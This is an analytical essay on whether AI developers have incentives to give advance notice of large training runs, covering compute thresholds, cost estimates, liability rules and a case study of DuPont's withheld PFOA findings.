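# Incentives to comply with advance notice of large AI training runs

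## What advance notice of a training run is and what it is for

A training run is the computation in which an AI model learns from data. Advance notice is information that an AI developer gives to a regulator, another state or the public about a very large training run, before it begins or while it is under way. The United States required such notice from 2023 until January 2025, the European Union requires it now, and researchers have proposed stricter versions. All of these rules depend on the developer to come forward, because the developer is the one who knows the plan. This raises the question of whether a developer gains by keeping quiet if the worst consequence is having to pay for whatever harm the model does.

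### Training runs and their size

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer uses data to adjust these numbers, often for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which they measure in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled.

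Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European rules start to apply, would take one such chip about 53,000 weeks, or 10,000 chips a little over five weeks. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At a third of full speed, the same run would take 10,000 chips about sixteen weeks.

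Turning FLOP into money takes one more step. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the main phase of training, they assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. With the chip in their example, a run of 10^26 FLOP then costs between $120 million and $560 million.

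Actual runs have exceeded that size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took 246 million chip-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. It puts the run at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The margin of error is wide because xAI's public statements were vague. Public figures for 2026 are even less precise. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the costliest run in Epoch AI's database, which as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. At that pace, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have cost about $1.7 billion. Outsiders can't tell whether growth slowed or a run of that size took place but is missing from the database, which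 covers only some models.

A developer can estimate how many FLOP a training run will use well before it starts. It has to secure the chips first. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, linked its 2026 results to computing capacity that it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The developer also has to find out what to train. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, Denain and Wu attribute only about a tenth to the final runs of released models. The rest went to other work, including smaller-scale trials, synthetic data and basic research. A developer that commits hundreds of millions of dollars to a final run will have planned how many chips it will use and for how long, and it can calculate the FLOP from those two numbers and the speed of the chips.

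The plan is still an estimate, since a developer may stop early or train for longer. There is also some dispute about which computation to count. A recital of the European Union's AI Act includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. They wrote before the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, and the later stages of training may add a larger share now. None of this matters for a run planned at ten times the legal threshold, but the definition can determine whether a developer planning a run just below the threshold has any duty.

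### Compute thresholds as a trigger

That legal limit is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set it at 10^26 FLOP and covered both planned and current runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

A duty to give advance notice can depend on a FLOP count because the count is available before training. A model's danger would be a more natural trigger, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, which is too late for advance notice. Heim and Koessler add that the count is easy to calculate, that the firm renting out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that a threshold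 based on it leaves small developers alone. They concede that the count tracks danger poorly, since some enormous models are harmless, some small ones are dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. They therefore want the threshold to work as a first filter, with closer tests to follow.

For a notice duty I-can't-see-it-coming errors of this sort are lopsided.

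The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, while a dangerous model below it can be trained without any notice. A fixed threshold also covers more runs each year. Epoch AI found that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### Notice, waiting, approval and incident reports

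People discussing advance notice tend to confuse four different duties. Suppose a developer plans a three-month training run starting on 1 March.

If the law requires only advance notice, the developer files its information by the legal deadline and can start on 1 March even if the regulator objects to the plan. Some laws let the developer file after the run starts, as long as it files before the run is complete.

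A waiting period delays the start of the run. If the law sets thirty days and the developer files on 20 February, the run can't begin until 22 March. If the regulator does nothing in those thirty days, the run can go ahead.

Approval reverses that default. The run can't begin until the regulator says yes, so a regulator who does nothing has stopped it.

Incident reporting is unrelated to the plan. The developer reports only after something has gone wrong, for example after someone steals a copy of the model's parameters. If nothing goes wrong, it can comply fully without telling anyone that the run took place.

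Belfield sees notice as an early step toward stricter regulation. Companies would first notify governments of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need permission, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. This is a political forecast, and a legislature could require notice without adopting the later steps. Arguments against licensing AI research are therefore not arguments against requiring notice.

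### Who receives the notice

The home regulator has the most options. It sits in the State of origin, meaning the state that hosts or controls the run. It can question the developer, reserve evaluators for the month when the model will be ready, and offer help against spies. It can also order changes if its law gives it the power.

An affected State, meaning one likely to suffer harm from an activity in another State, has no such authority over the developer. If it receives notice, it can strengthen the defences of its banks and hospitals, ask the State of origin for assurances, or protest before the run begins.

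Members of the public can't order the developer to do anything either, but schools and retraining services can use the notice to prepare, and researchers can later compare the developer's predictions with what it built. Public notice also reaches the developer's competitors and anyone who wants to break into the data centre.

### What a notice could contain

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, "as appropriate, before and during training", and to be open about how they do it. They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.

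*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) turns those promises into eight items a company could disclose before a run starts.

| What the developer discloses | What a recipient could do with it | Why the developer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Schedule safety tests and public preparations | Competitors could infer release dates |
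| Expected FLOP | See whether the run will cross a threshold | Competitors could infer costs and performance |
| Description of the data, such as biological sequences, and steps against tampering | Judge whether the model might help with biological weapons | Data is a competitive asset, and disclosure could feed copyright suits |
| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Prepare for new risks | Competitors could infer performance |
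| Plans for monitoring during training | Check that the company is watching for surprises | Details could expose weak points |
| Site, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster | Confirm that no secret run is under way, and assess threats to the site | Attackers could pick a target, and competitors could infer costs |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | See where the company needs help | Full details would guide attackers |
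| Internal and external evaluators, with their resources and time | Judge whether the testing is serious | Little reason, since companies publish this after training anyway |

One of the three benefits Belfield expects from advance notice is shared awareness and preparedness. Until recently governments learned of a powerful new model from a company's blog post, and he worries that a government taken by surprise may overreact. This has improved less than one might hope. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus for investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

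Advance notice also helps regulators assess and manage risk. Belfield points out that the dates, FLOP, data and expected capability in a notice should fit together, because researchers have measured how performance grows with computation and data. A regulator can therefore check the parts of a notice against each other. For example, a developer might declare 10^25 FLOP for a 90-day run on 50,000 chips of the type in Denain and Wu's formula. At the rates of use they assume, those chips would perform between 6 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least six times the declared figure, and the regulator could ask the developer to explain the difference. The check doesn't work if a developer carefully falsifies the figures so that they agree, or files no notice.

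The remaining benefit he describes is predictability and accountability. If a company names its evaluators beforehand and says how many weeks they will have, others can easily check later whether it did what it said. These benefits go mostly to people other than the developer, although the developer would gain something from quicker testing and government help with security.

Belfield also answers three objections. One is that notice is a burden. He replies that a frontier run is expensive and planned long in advance, that the documents would cost a small fraction of the run, and that companies already have all the information. He seems right about the cost of writing a notice, but his reply leaves out what may happen after a regulator reads it, such as questions or delay, which may concern a developer much more.

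On security, he would let a company state publicly that its protection is adequate and give the details only to its government, including where it stands on the five-level security scale of the research organisation RAND. How well this arrangement protects the developer depends on how well the government protects its own files. He thinks attempts to keep the site secret are likely to fail anyway, because a cluster that draws a gigawatt of power is hard to hide and satellites can often identify its energy supply.

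Belfield's answer on commercial secrecy is his least definite. He concludes that, for dates, FLOP and data, the company's interest must be weighed against the public's, but he doesn't settle who should weigh them. Under a voluntary commitment, that will in practice be the company. He does say that disclosure to the public or to a government should not breach competition law, although a private exchange among selected competitors might.

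### Liability and penalties

A law can create financial consequences for a developer's conduct in several ways. Suppose that criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital loses $50 million.

Compensatory liability is a duty to pay for harm that has occurred, and the victim's loss sets the amount. The developer owes the hospital $50 million if a court holds it liable for the attack, but would owe nothing if there had been no attack. Some legal systems also let courts award punitive damages, a sum beyond the loss, to punish or deter.

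Strict liability and negligence are alternative rules for when the developer must pay. Under strict liability, the developer must pay if the hospital proves that the developer's activity caused the loss, no matter how careful the developer was.

Under negligence, the hospital must also prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a prudent company would have run. This depends largely on what the developer could have foreseen. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the amount of training computation as one indicator of foreseeability, which would make it harder for the developer of a very large model to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

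A penalty for silence is a sanction for failing to give notice, such as a fine for each day after the deadline. The developer owes it even if no harm follows. Because there may be no victim whose loss could set the amount, legislators have to base it on something else, such as the company's turnover or the cost of the run. The regulator needs to prove only that the run was large enough to require notice and that none arrived in time.

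## What a developer gains by silence when damages are the only sanction

Suppose a law requires notice of every training run above 10^26 FLOP but sets no penalty for failing to give it. A developer that stays silent risks only a claim for damages, and only if its model later harms somebody. It gains by staying silent if giving notice would cost more than the damages that notice might spare it.

### The choice step by step

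Let c be the developer's net loss from giving notice. It includes the paperwork, any delay while the developer answers the regulator's questions, leaks to competitors, and the chance that the regulator uses another of its powers to stop the run, minus any benefit to the developer.

Notice may also make harm less likely, because a regulator who knows about the run can press for better safeguards. Let p0 be the chance of serious harm if the developer stays silent and p1 the chance if it gives notice.

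Even when harm occurs, the developer may never pay for it. Victims have to discover that an AI model played a part, identify the model, sue, win and collect. Let r be the chance that all of this happens. If victims identified the developer 80 percent of the time, won or settled 70 percent of those cases, and collected in 90 percent of the cases they won or settled, r would be about 0.5.

The developer also can't pay more than it has. If the harm is H and the developer can pay at most W, the victims receive at most min(H, W), the smaller of the two.

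A silent developer therefore expects to pay p0 × r × min(H, W) in damages, and a developer that gives notice expects to pay p1 × r × min(H, W). If the law does set a penalty F for silence, and d is the chance that somebody finds the silence out, the silent developer expects to pay a further d × F. Silence is the cheaper choice when

c > (p0 − p1) × r × min(H, W) + d × F

With compensation as the only sanction, F is zero and the last term drops out.

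This analysis assumes the developer cares only about expected money. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it would be a mistake to see frontier companies as driven entirely by narrow self-interest, but also a mistake to expect much more altruism from them than from other makers of dangerous products. The assumption is still fair for judging a law, because the law has to work on the least public-spirited developer above the threshold.

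### An illustrative example

The numbers that follow are invented. A developer is planning a run worth $1 billion to it, and giving notice would cost it $50 million. Of this, $25 million comes from delay, $10 million from leaks, and $15 million from a 1.5 percent chance of losing the run altogether. The chance of a disaster is 1 percent if the developer stays silent and 0.8 percent if it gives notice. The disaster would do $100 billion of harm, the developer could pay $20 billion, and r is 0.5. Notice then saves the developer

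(0.01 − 0.008) × 0.5 × $20 billion = $20 million

It would be spending $50 million to save $20 million, so it stays silent and is $30 million better off.

The calculation is different for the people who might suffer the disaster. Notice reduces their expected harm by $200 million, which is 0.2 percent of $100 billion. Even if the developer's whole $50 million cost counts as a loss to society, notice has a net benefit of $150 million, minus whatever the regulator spends on reading it. The true loss to society is probably a little smaller than $50 million, since competitors gain some of what the developer loses through leaks.

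The two sums differ so much because the developer expects to bear only a tenth of any harm. It can pay only a fifth of the damages and has to pay in only half the cases. It would give notice voluntarily only if notice cut the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points, which is half the risk in this example. For society, a cut of 0.05 points would be enough to cover the cost of notice.

Nobody can measure p0 and p1 for a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer's decision depends on its own opinion of the risk. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, and that notice would still lower this by a fifth, its expected saving falls to $2 million. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, worry that the companies most eager to build and release models are the ones that judge their models safest, however irrationally. Those companies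 would also see the least point in giving notice.

### When a developer would give notice unprompted

Compensation sometimes works. In the table, one or two assumptions change at a time, while the cost of notice stays at $50 million.

| Assumption changed | What notice saves the developer | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | Silence |
| Victims always collect what the developer has (r = 1) | $40 million | Silence |
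| Developer can pay for the whole harm (W = $100 billion) | $100 million | Notice |
| Both of these | $200 million | Notice |
| Notice does not change the risk (p1 = 1 percent) | Nothing | Silence |

A developer that is certain to pay for all the harm it causes saves as much from notice as society does, so it would give notice to protect itself even without a legal duty. Defenders of liability have this case in mind, and they are right about it.

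On these numbers, the developer's wealth matters more than the reliability of the courts. Even with perfectly reliable courts, the developer would gain $10 million by staying silent, whereas a developer with more than $50 billion would give notice even though victims collect only half the time. But stock market value is a poor measure of W, even for the largest companies, because investors pay for future profits and would expect much lower ones from a company whose model had just done $100 billion of damage. A parent company may also place a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

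Reducing the cost of giving notice, c, would also help. If the regulator caused no delay and prevented all leaks, c would fall to $15 million, and the original developer would give notice even if nothing else changed.

### When notice leaves the risk as it was

Compensation is least effective in the last row of the table, where the disaster is just as likely with notice as without it. Notice then saves the developer nothing in damages, however rich it is and however reliable the courts are, so any burden of giving notice is a reason for silence. Notice could easily fail to reduce the risk, because the regulator might lack the staff to read what it receives or the power to act on it, and an affected State has no authority over a foreign developer.

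Such a notice may still be valuable because the recipients can prepare. Suppose a warning gives hospitals and banks time to strengthen their systems, reducing the harm from a disaster from $100 billion to $60 billion. If the chance of disaster stays at 1 percent, the expected harm to those affected falls by $400 million. A developer able to pay for all the harm would also benefit, because it would owe less in damages. The developer in the example saves nothing, because it would lose its $20 billion either way.

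Ramakrishnan makes the same point about safeguards. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. One way could destroy $1 trillion of property and the other, more profitable, could destroy $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer way.

Some notices reduce neither the chance of harm nor its size. People who receive one can still protest or buy insurance for themselves, and after an accident they have a better idea of whom to sue. Some would say they had a right to know. Courts can't easily award damages for the lack of such a notice, because a hospital that would have suffered the same attack even with notice has lost nothing through the developer's silence. If legislators want notice for these reasons, they have to attach a sanction to the silence itself.

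### Why damages fall short of the harm

Law and economics scholars worked out most of this comparison decades before anyone trained a large AI model. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a party that chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance that someone sues, h is the harm and y is the party's assets. If the only form of care is a notice that costs c and lowers the chance of harm from p0 to p1, the party faces the comparison above without the penalty. Shavell proves that the party takes the socially best level of care only if a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the harm. Otherwise it behaves as if the harm were q × min(h, y), which in the example is $10 billion instead of $100 billion.

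Shavell notes that a suit may never come because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe similar obstacles to suits over AI. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Several firms may have handled the model between its developer and the thief. Courts don't usually compensate some injuries, such as interference in an election, and they sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair. Victims who do sue may wait years for a judgment.

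Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each party is, so it must set one standard for everybody, based on the average. The safer parties then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Regulation still does better than liability if suits are rare enough, assets small enough or the parties similar enough. It is often best to use both. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, says the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether it would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

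Advance notice is a form of regulation meant to give regulators information, and their lack of that information is the main argument for liability. Legislators who enforce a notice duty through damages alone are therefore relying on liability to make regulation possible. This works best for solvent developers whose harms are easy to trace, and those developers need regulation least.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability the same as one that leads to $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Such people take too little care and do too many dangerous things. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

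The AI developer could make the same mistake. If it stays silent, its run causes $1 billion in expected harm (1 percent of $100 billion), but it expects to pay only $100 million in damages. It would go ahead even if it expected a profit of only $500 million. That is half the expected harm, so society would be better off without the run, leaving aside any benefit to other people. Nobody outside the company would know about the run in time to object.

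Such a firm could raise W by buying insurance, but Shavell shows why it may not want to. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A firm that cares only about expected money won't buy the policy unless the law requires it to.

Ramakrishnan adds a case in which W falls almost to zero. A developer has already caused a ruinous accident and is waiting for the judgment. It expects to lose everything anyway, so it has little more to lose from another accident, and a profitable gamble may be its only hope of survival. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Such a developer would have hardly any reason to give notice of its next run, although its regulator would have more reason than usual to want that notice.

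### Silence as evidence of carelessness

The example so far assumes strict liability. A negligence rule can change the result even without a penalty for silence. As Shavell explains in his 1986 article, a party benefits from taking care under strict liability only because an accident becomes less likely, while under negligence a careful party escapes liability altogether.

Suppose courts treat a missed statutory notice as carelessness, and the developer has been careful in every other respect. If it gives notice, it pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster. If it stays silent, it expects to pay 1 percent × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 million. It now prefers to give notice, although its wealth and the courts' reliability are unchanged.

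American courts could partly achieve this. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a company violates a statute designed to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A notice law may not meet that condition. The developer could argue that legislators wanted to keep the government informed about the industry, not to protect hospitals from hackers. Filing the notice would not guarantee that the developer avoids liability either, since courts usually regard compliance with regulations as necessary for reasonable care but not sufficient.

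The larger obstacle is causation. Ramakrishnan stresses that a victim must connect her injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct. It isn't enough to show that the developer was careless and that its model did the damage. A hospital would have to prove that, if the developer had filed, the regulator would have read the notice, found the weakness and persuaded the developer to fix it, and that the fix would have stopped the attack.

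In the example, eight out of ten disasters would happen even with notice, so silence probably didn't cause any particular disaster. A hospital with no better evidence could not meet the usual civil standard of proof, which is that the claim is more likely true than not. Neither could any other victim, so the otherwise careful developer would owe nothing for its silence. Negligence would then give it less reason to file notice than strict liability, under which filing at least saved it $20 million.

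Ramakrishnan thinks courts are more flexible than this. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts often presume that the injured person would have heeded the warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962) is closer to a case of missed notice. A ship's captain decided not to search for a crew member who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. A search might well have failed, but the appeals court held the defendant liable for full damages.

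If courts applied such reasoning to advance notice, the silent developer's expected damages would return to $100 million, giving it good reason to file. Expected damages for silence can therefore range from zero to $100 million, depending on the rule on causation. Applying the reasoning this way would considerably extend the existing cases, though. A court that presumes an injured person would have heeded a warning is guessing about one person's behaviour. After a missed notice, it would have to guess what a government agency would have done and whether the developer would have listened. If the agency had ignored every other notice it received, the developer's lawyers would certainly cite that in its defence.

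Economists also dispute Shavell's broader claim that negligence works better than strict liability for injurers who can't pay or who aren't sued. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) argue that these two problems affect behaviour differently in a more realistic model, and that injurers can take less care under negligence than under strict liability.

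### Whether a record helps or hurts the developer

The formula uses the same r whether or not the developer gives notice. But lawyers may later read the notice, and if it makes the developer more likely to pay after an accident, some or all of the $20 million saving disappears. In the example, the saving is gone once notice raises r from 50 to 62.5 percent, because the developer would then expect to pay $100 million in damages with or without notice. If notice raised r further, it would increase the developer's expected damages.

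Ramakrishnan argues that liability often discourages companies from testing their products for dangers, or from looking closely at what the tests find. A test may produce evidence that a product can cause a certain harm and that the company knew, which may expose the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. Bad publicity would discourage testing even if nobody could sue, but lawsuits make the problem worse. He thinks this matters more for AI than for most products, because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

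He doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would still have to prove what caused their injury, so the developer would still have reason to avoid evidence about causes. He gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model. If people use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs that help victims trace an attack. If it publishes the parameters for anyone to download, victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. The developer can therefore reduce its risk of being held liable by choosing the more dangerous form of release. He concludes that any form of compensatory liability will tend to discourage investigation and disclosure, and that governments need rules that apply before harm occurs. In 2024 he suggested building on tort law instead, because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but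 he now thinks they are emerging.

By contrast, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) claim in *Catastrophic Liability* that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers, because a company with good records can show a court that it took reasonable care. They cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, who drew on work with judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough documentation of governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also cite aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout the software's life and the industry has kept innovating.

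This effect would have to be large to make the developer in the example give notice. Notice would need to cut the chance of paying after a disaster from 50 percent to below about 31 percent. Expected damages would then fall from $100 million to less than $50 million, and the saving would cover the cost of notice.

That seems optimistic. Nuclear operators and aircraft software makers work under strict regulators who demand records anyway, so their experience is a poor guide to what a company will do when it is free to keep quiet. The healthcare example that Kierans and colleagues use even supports the opposite conclusion. They report that courts struggle to tell whether a doctor's error or an AI malfunction harmed a patient, and they treat this as an argument for more documentation. Patients and society have good reason to want those records, but a developer that wants to avoid paying damages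 may be content to leave the cause unclear.

Their claim is also limited to responsible developers. They argue that voluntary standards already help define reasonable care in American courts. These standards include guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that developers should have a plan to halt development of a dangerously risky system. By their account, many frontier companies don't appear to have such a plan and may already be breaching their duty. These are the companies a regulator would most want to hear from, and honest records from them would help their victims.

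A careful developer can document every test, store the files and produce them if someone sues, without telling the regulator anything beforehand. It then gets most of the legal protection that Kierans and colleagues describe. Missing a statutory notice might weaken its claim to have taken care, but only if the court considers the breach relevant, which again raises the problem of causation.

Ramakrishnan's argument is the stronger one when a notice describes dangers. If a developer must report that its next model may help people make biological weapons, it gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the risk. His argument is weaker for a notice that contains only the dates and the expected FLOP. The company renting out the chips already has much of that information, and the figures reveal little about any particular danger, even if a court treats a high FLOP count as bearing on foreseeability.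 Liability is therefore likely to discourage developers from disclosing dangers more than from reporting dates and FLOP.

Mandatory disclosure can discourage firms from investigating risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Firms investigate more when they may withhold bad results than when they must publish everything they learn, because they can still use good results to increase sales. Either rule can be better for society. Consumers can't assume the worst about a silent firm, since it may not have done the research. Similarly, a regulator who has received no notice can't tell whether a developer is hiding a training run or not doing one.

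Their model is about customers, who buy less when they hear bad news, so it applies only partly to regulators. Having to report a run's dates and FLOP won't discourage a developer from working them out, because it can't plan the run without them. But if it must report whatever it knows about what the model will be able to do, it may avoid finding out. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could also control how much firms investigate. Similarly, Ramakrishnan calls for laws that make developers investigate their risks and let independent parties check the work.

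## DuPont and the chemical it did not report

The American chemical company DuPont had a duty to report what it knew about the dangers of its products. In 1981 it began to withhold findings about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, and it paid a penalty for this 24 years later. Lawsuits have since made its internal papers public, so outsiders can estimate what withholding the findings was worth to DuPont. Unlike the developer in the earlier example, DuPont could afford to pay for the harm it did, so a lack of money can't explain its choices.

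### What DuPont knew

DuPont bought PFOA from 3M and used it from 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, near the Ohio border, to stabilise the reaction that produces Teflon. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, report that by 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA through its smokestacks, into the Ohio River and into landfills, from which it leached into wells.

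By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA had killed dogs in the laboratory and that it builds up in the body.

In March 1981, 3M told DuPont about a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont's scientists judged the study valid, and the company began monitoring the babies of women who worked with PFOA. It found the chemical in umbilical cord blood. Two babies had eye and nostril defects, out of seven according to Shapira and Zingales, or five according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*. Either way, the rate was above the 20 percent that DuPont's own guidelines had treated as alarming. DuPont moved female employees away from PFOA but did not tell the neighbours or the federal regulator, the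 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

3M reported the rat findings in a letter dated 20 March 1981, filed under the law's reporting rule, and wrote to DuPont's laboratory about it a week later. Both letters appear in the exhibit list that EPA (2016) published from its later case against DuPont. In March 1982 a member of that laboratory wrote to EPA about PFOA crossing the placenta in rats. By then DuPont had known for about ten months that PFOA also crossed the placenta in humans.

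In 1984 DuPont had employees collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains. The samples contained PFOA. According to EPA (2004), by 1991 DuPont had information that local water supplies contained more PFOA than its own guideline of one part per billion allowed.

### What the law required

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, requires companies to tell EPA immediately when they obtain information about a substantial risk from a chemical they make, process or distribute. EPA could seek a penalty of $25,000 for each day of delay, or up to $27,500 for days after January 1997.

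EPA depended heavily on these reports for older chemicals. Shapira and Zingales explain that the Act presumed chemicals already on the market to be safe, and that EPA couldn't restrict PFOA or order tests of it without evidence of substantial risk. DuPont and 3M held most of that evidence. A company that withheld its evidence therefore also kept EPA from gaining the power to act.

Companies could excuse their silence by telling themselves that they had evidence of some risk but not of a "substantial" one. This excuse is weak for the 1981 findings, since 3M had thought the results in rats alone worth reporting. But many companies seem to have read the duty narrowly. When EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 of them, four times as many reports as in the previous fifteen years combined.

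### What DuPont eventually paid

The secret came out through the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's papers in their lawsuit and sent the EPA a 951-page submission in March 2001.

EPA brought its case in 2004 and settled it in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on projects, for the usually quoted total of $16.5 million. The projects were $5 million of research into whether nine DuPont products break down into PFOA and $1.25 million for safer chemistry teaching in local schools (EPA 2005). Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). According to PCI Magazine's *DuPont Settles With U.S. EPA on PFOA Reporting Matter*, DuPont's lawyers had said that the allegations had no legal basis, and the company settled without admitting liability.

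EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that the agency could have sought $313 million, and put annual Teflon profits at about $200 million. The cash penalty was about 3 percent of that maximum and less than three weeks of Teflon profits.

Private claims cost DuPont far more. It settled with the Tennants in 2001 for an undisclosed sum. It then settled a class action by local residents over their drinking water for a reported $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring valued at around $350 million. An independent panel of scientists used the study to link PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 3,500 residents with those diseases had claims. Juries in the first few trials awarded between $1.6 million and $12.5 million each, and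 in February 2017 DuPont settled all the claims for $670.7 million, or about $190,000 per claim.

A company deciding whether to pollute in 1984 would have valued these payments at much less than their face value, because it could earn interest on the money until they came due. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8 percent a year, the rate on short-term government debt at the time. The last column below shows each payment discounted at that rate.

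| Year | Payment | Amount | Worth in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fine by West Virginia | $0.2 million | $0.06 million |
| 2005 | EPA settlement for failing to report | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 2005 | Residents' class action, with study and monitoring | about $457 million | $64 million |
| 2017 | Individual injury claims | $670.7 million | $31 million |

The $1.14 billion total falls to about $97 million, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million. The 2017 settlement is the largest in the table, but it contributes only about half as much to the reduced total as the 2005 class action.

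### Whether polluting paid

In May 1984 the heads of DuPont's nine business units met to decide what to do about PFOA. They could stop using it, keep using it but install equipment to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives chose to carry on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales reconstruct the choice from the memo of that meeting and other internal papers. DuPont's managers thought that giving up PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk. Shapira and Zingales value that profit at about $1.1 billion in 1984 money. An incinerator to destroy the emissions would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all. They put the harm to health at $369 million or more, so for society the incinerator would have been well worth building. Their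 estimate of the harm counts only six diseases among 70,000 residents and leaves out all damage to the environment.

For DuPont, it was worth buying only if the chance of having to pay the $100 million was above about 19 percent ($18.8 million divided by $100 million). Below that, polluting cost less, even for managers who foresaw every later payment.

The 19 percent break-even chance is a rough estimate. The paper's appendix gives a rate of 13.5 percent for ten-year government debt at the time of the meeting, and using that rate for both the incinerator and the sanctions raises the break-even chance to about 27 percent. The calculation also assumes that an incinerator would have spared DuPont the whole $100 million, although by 1984 the plant had already spent 33 years emitting a chemical that doesn't break down. If an incinerator would have prevented only half the liability, the break-even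 chance doubles. But the calculation leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, and including it would lower the break-even chance.

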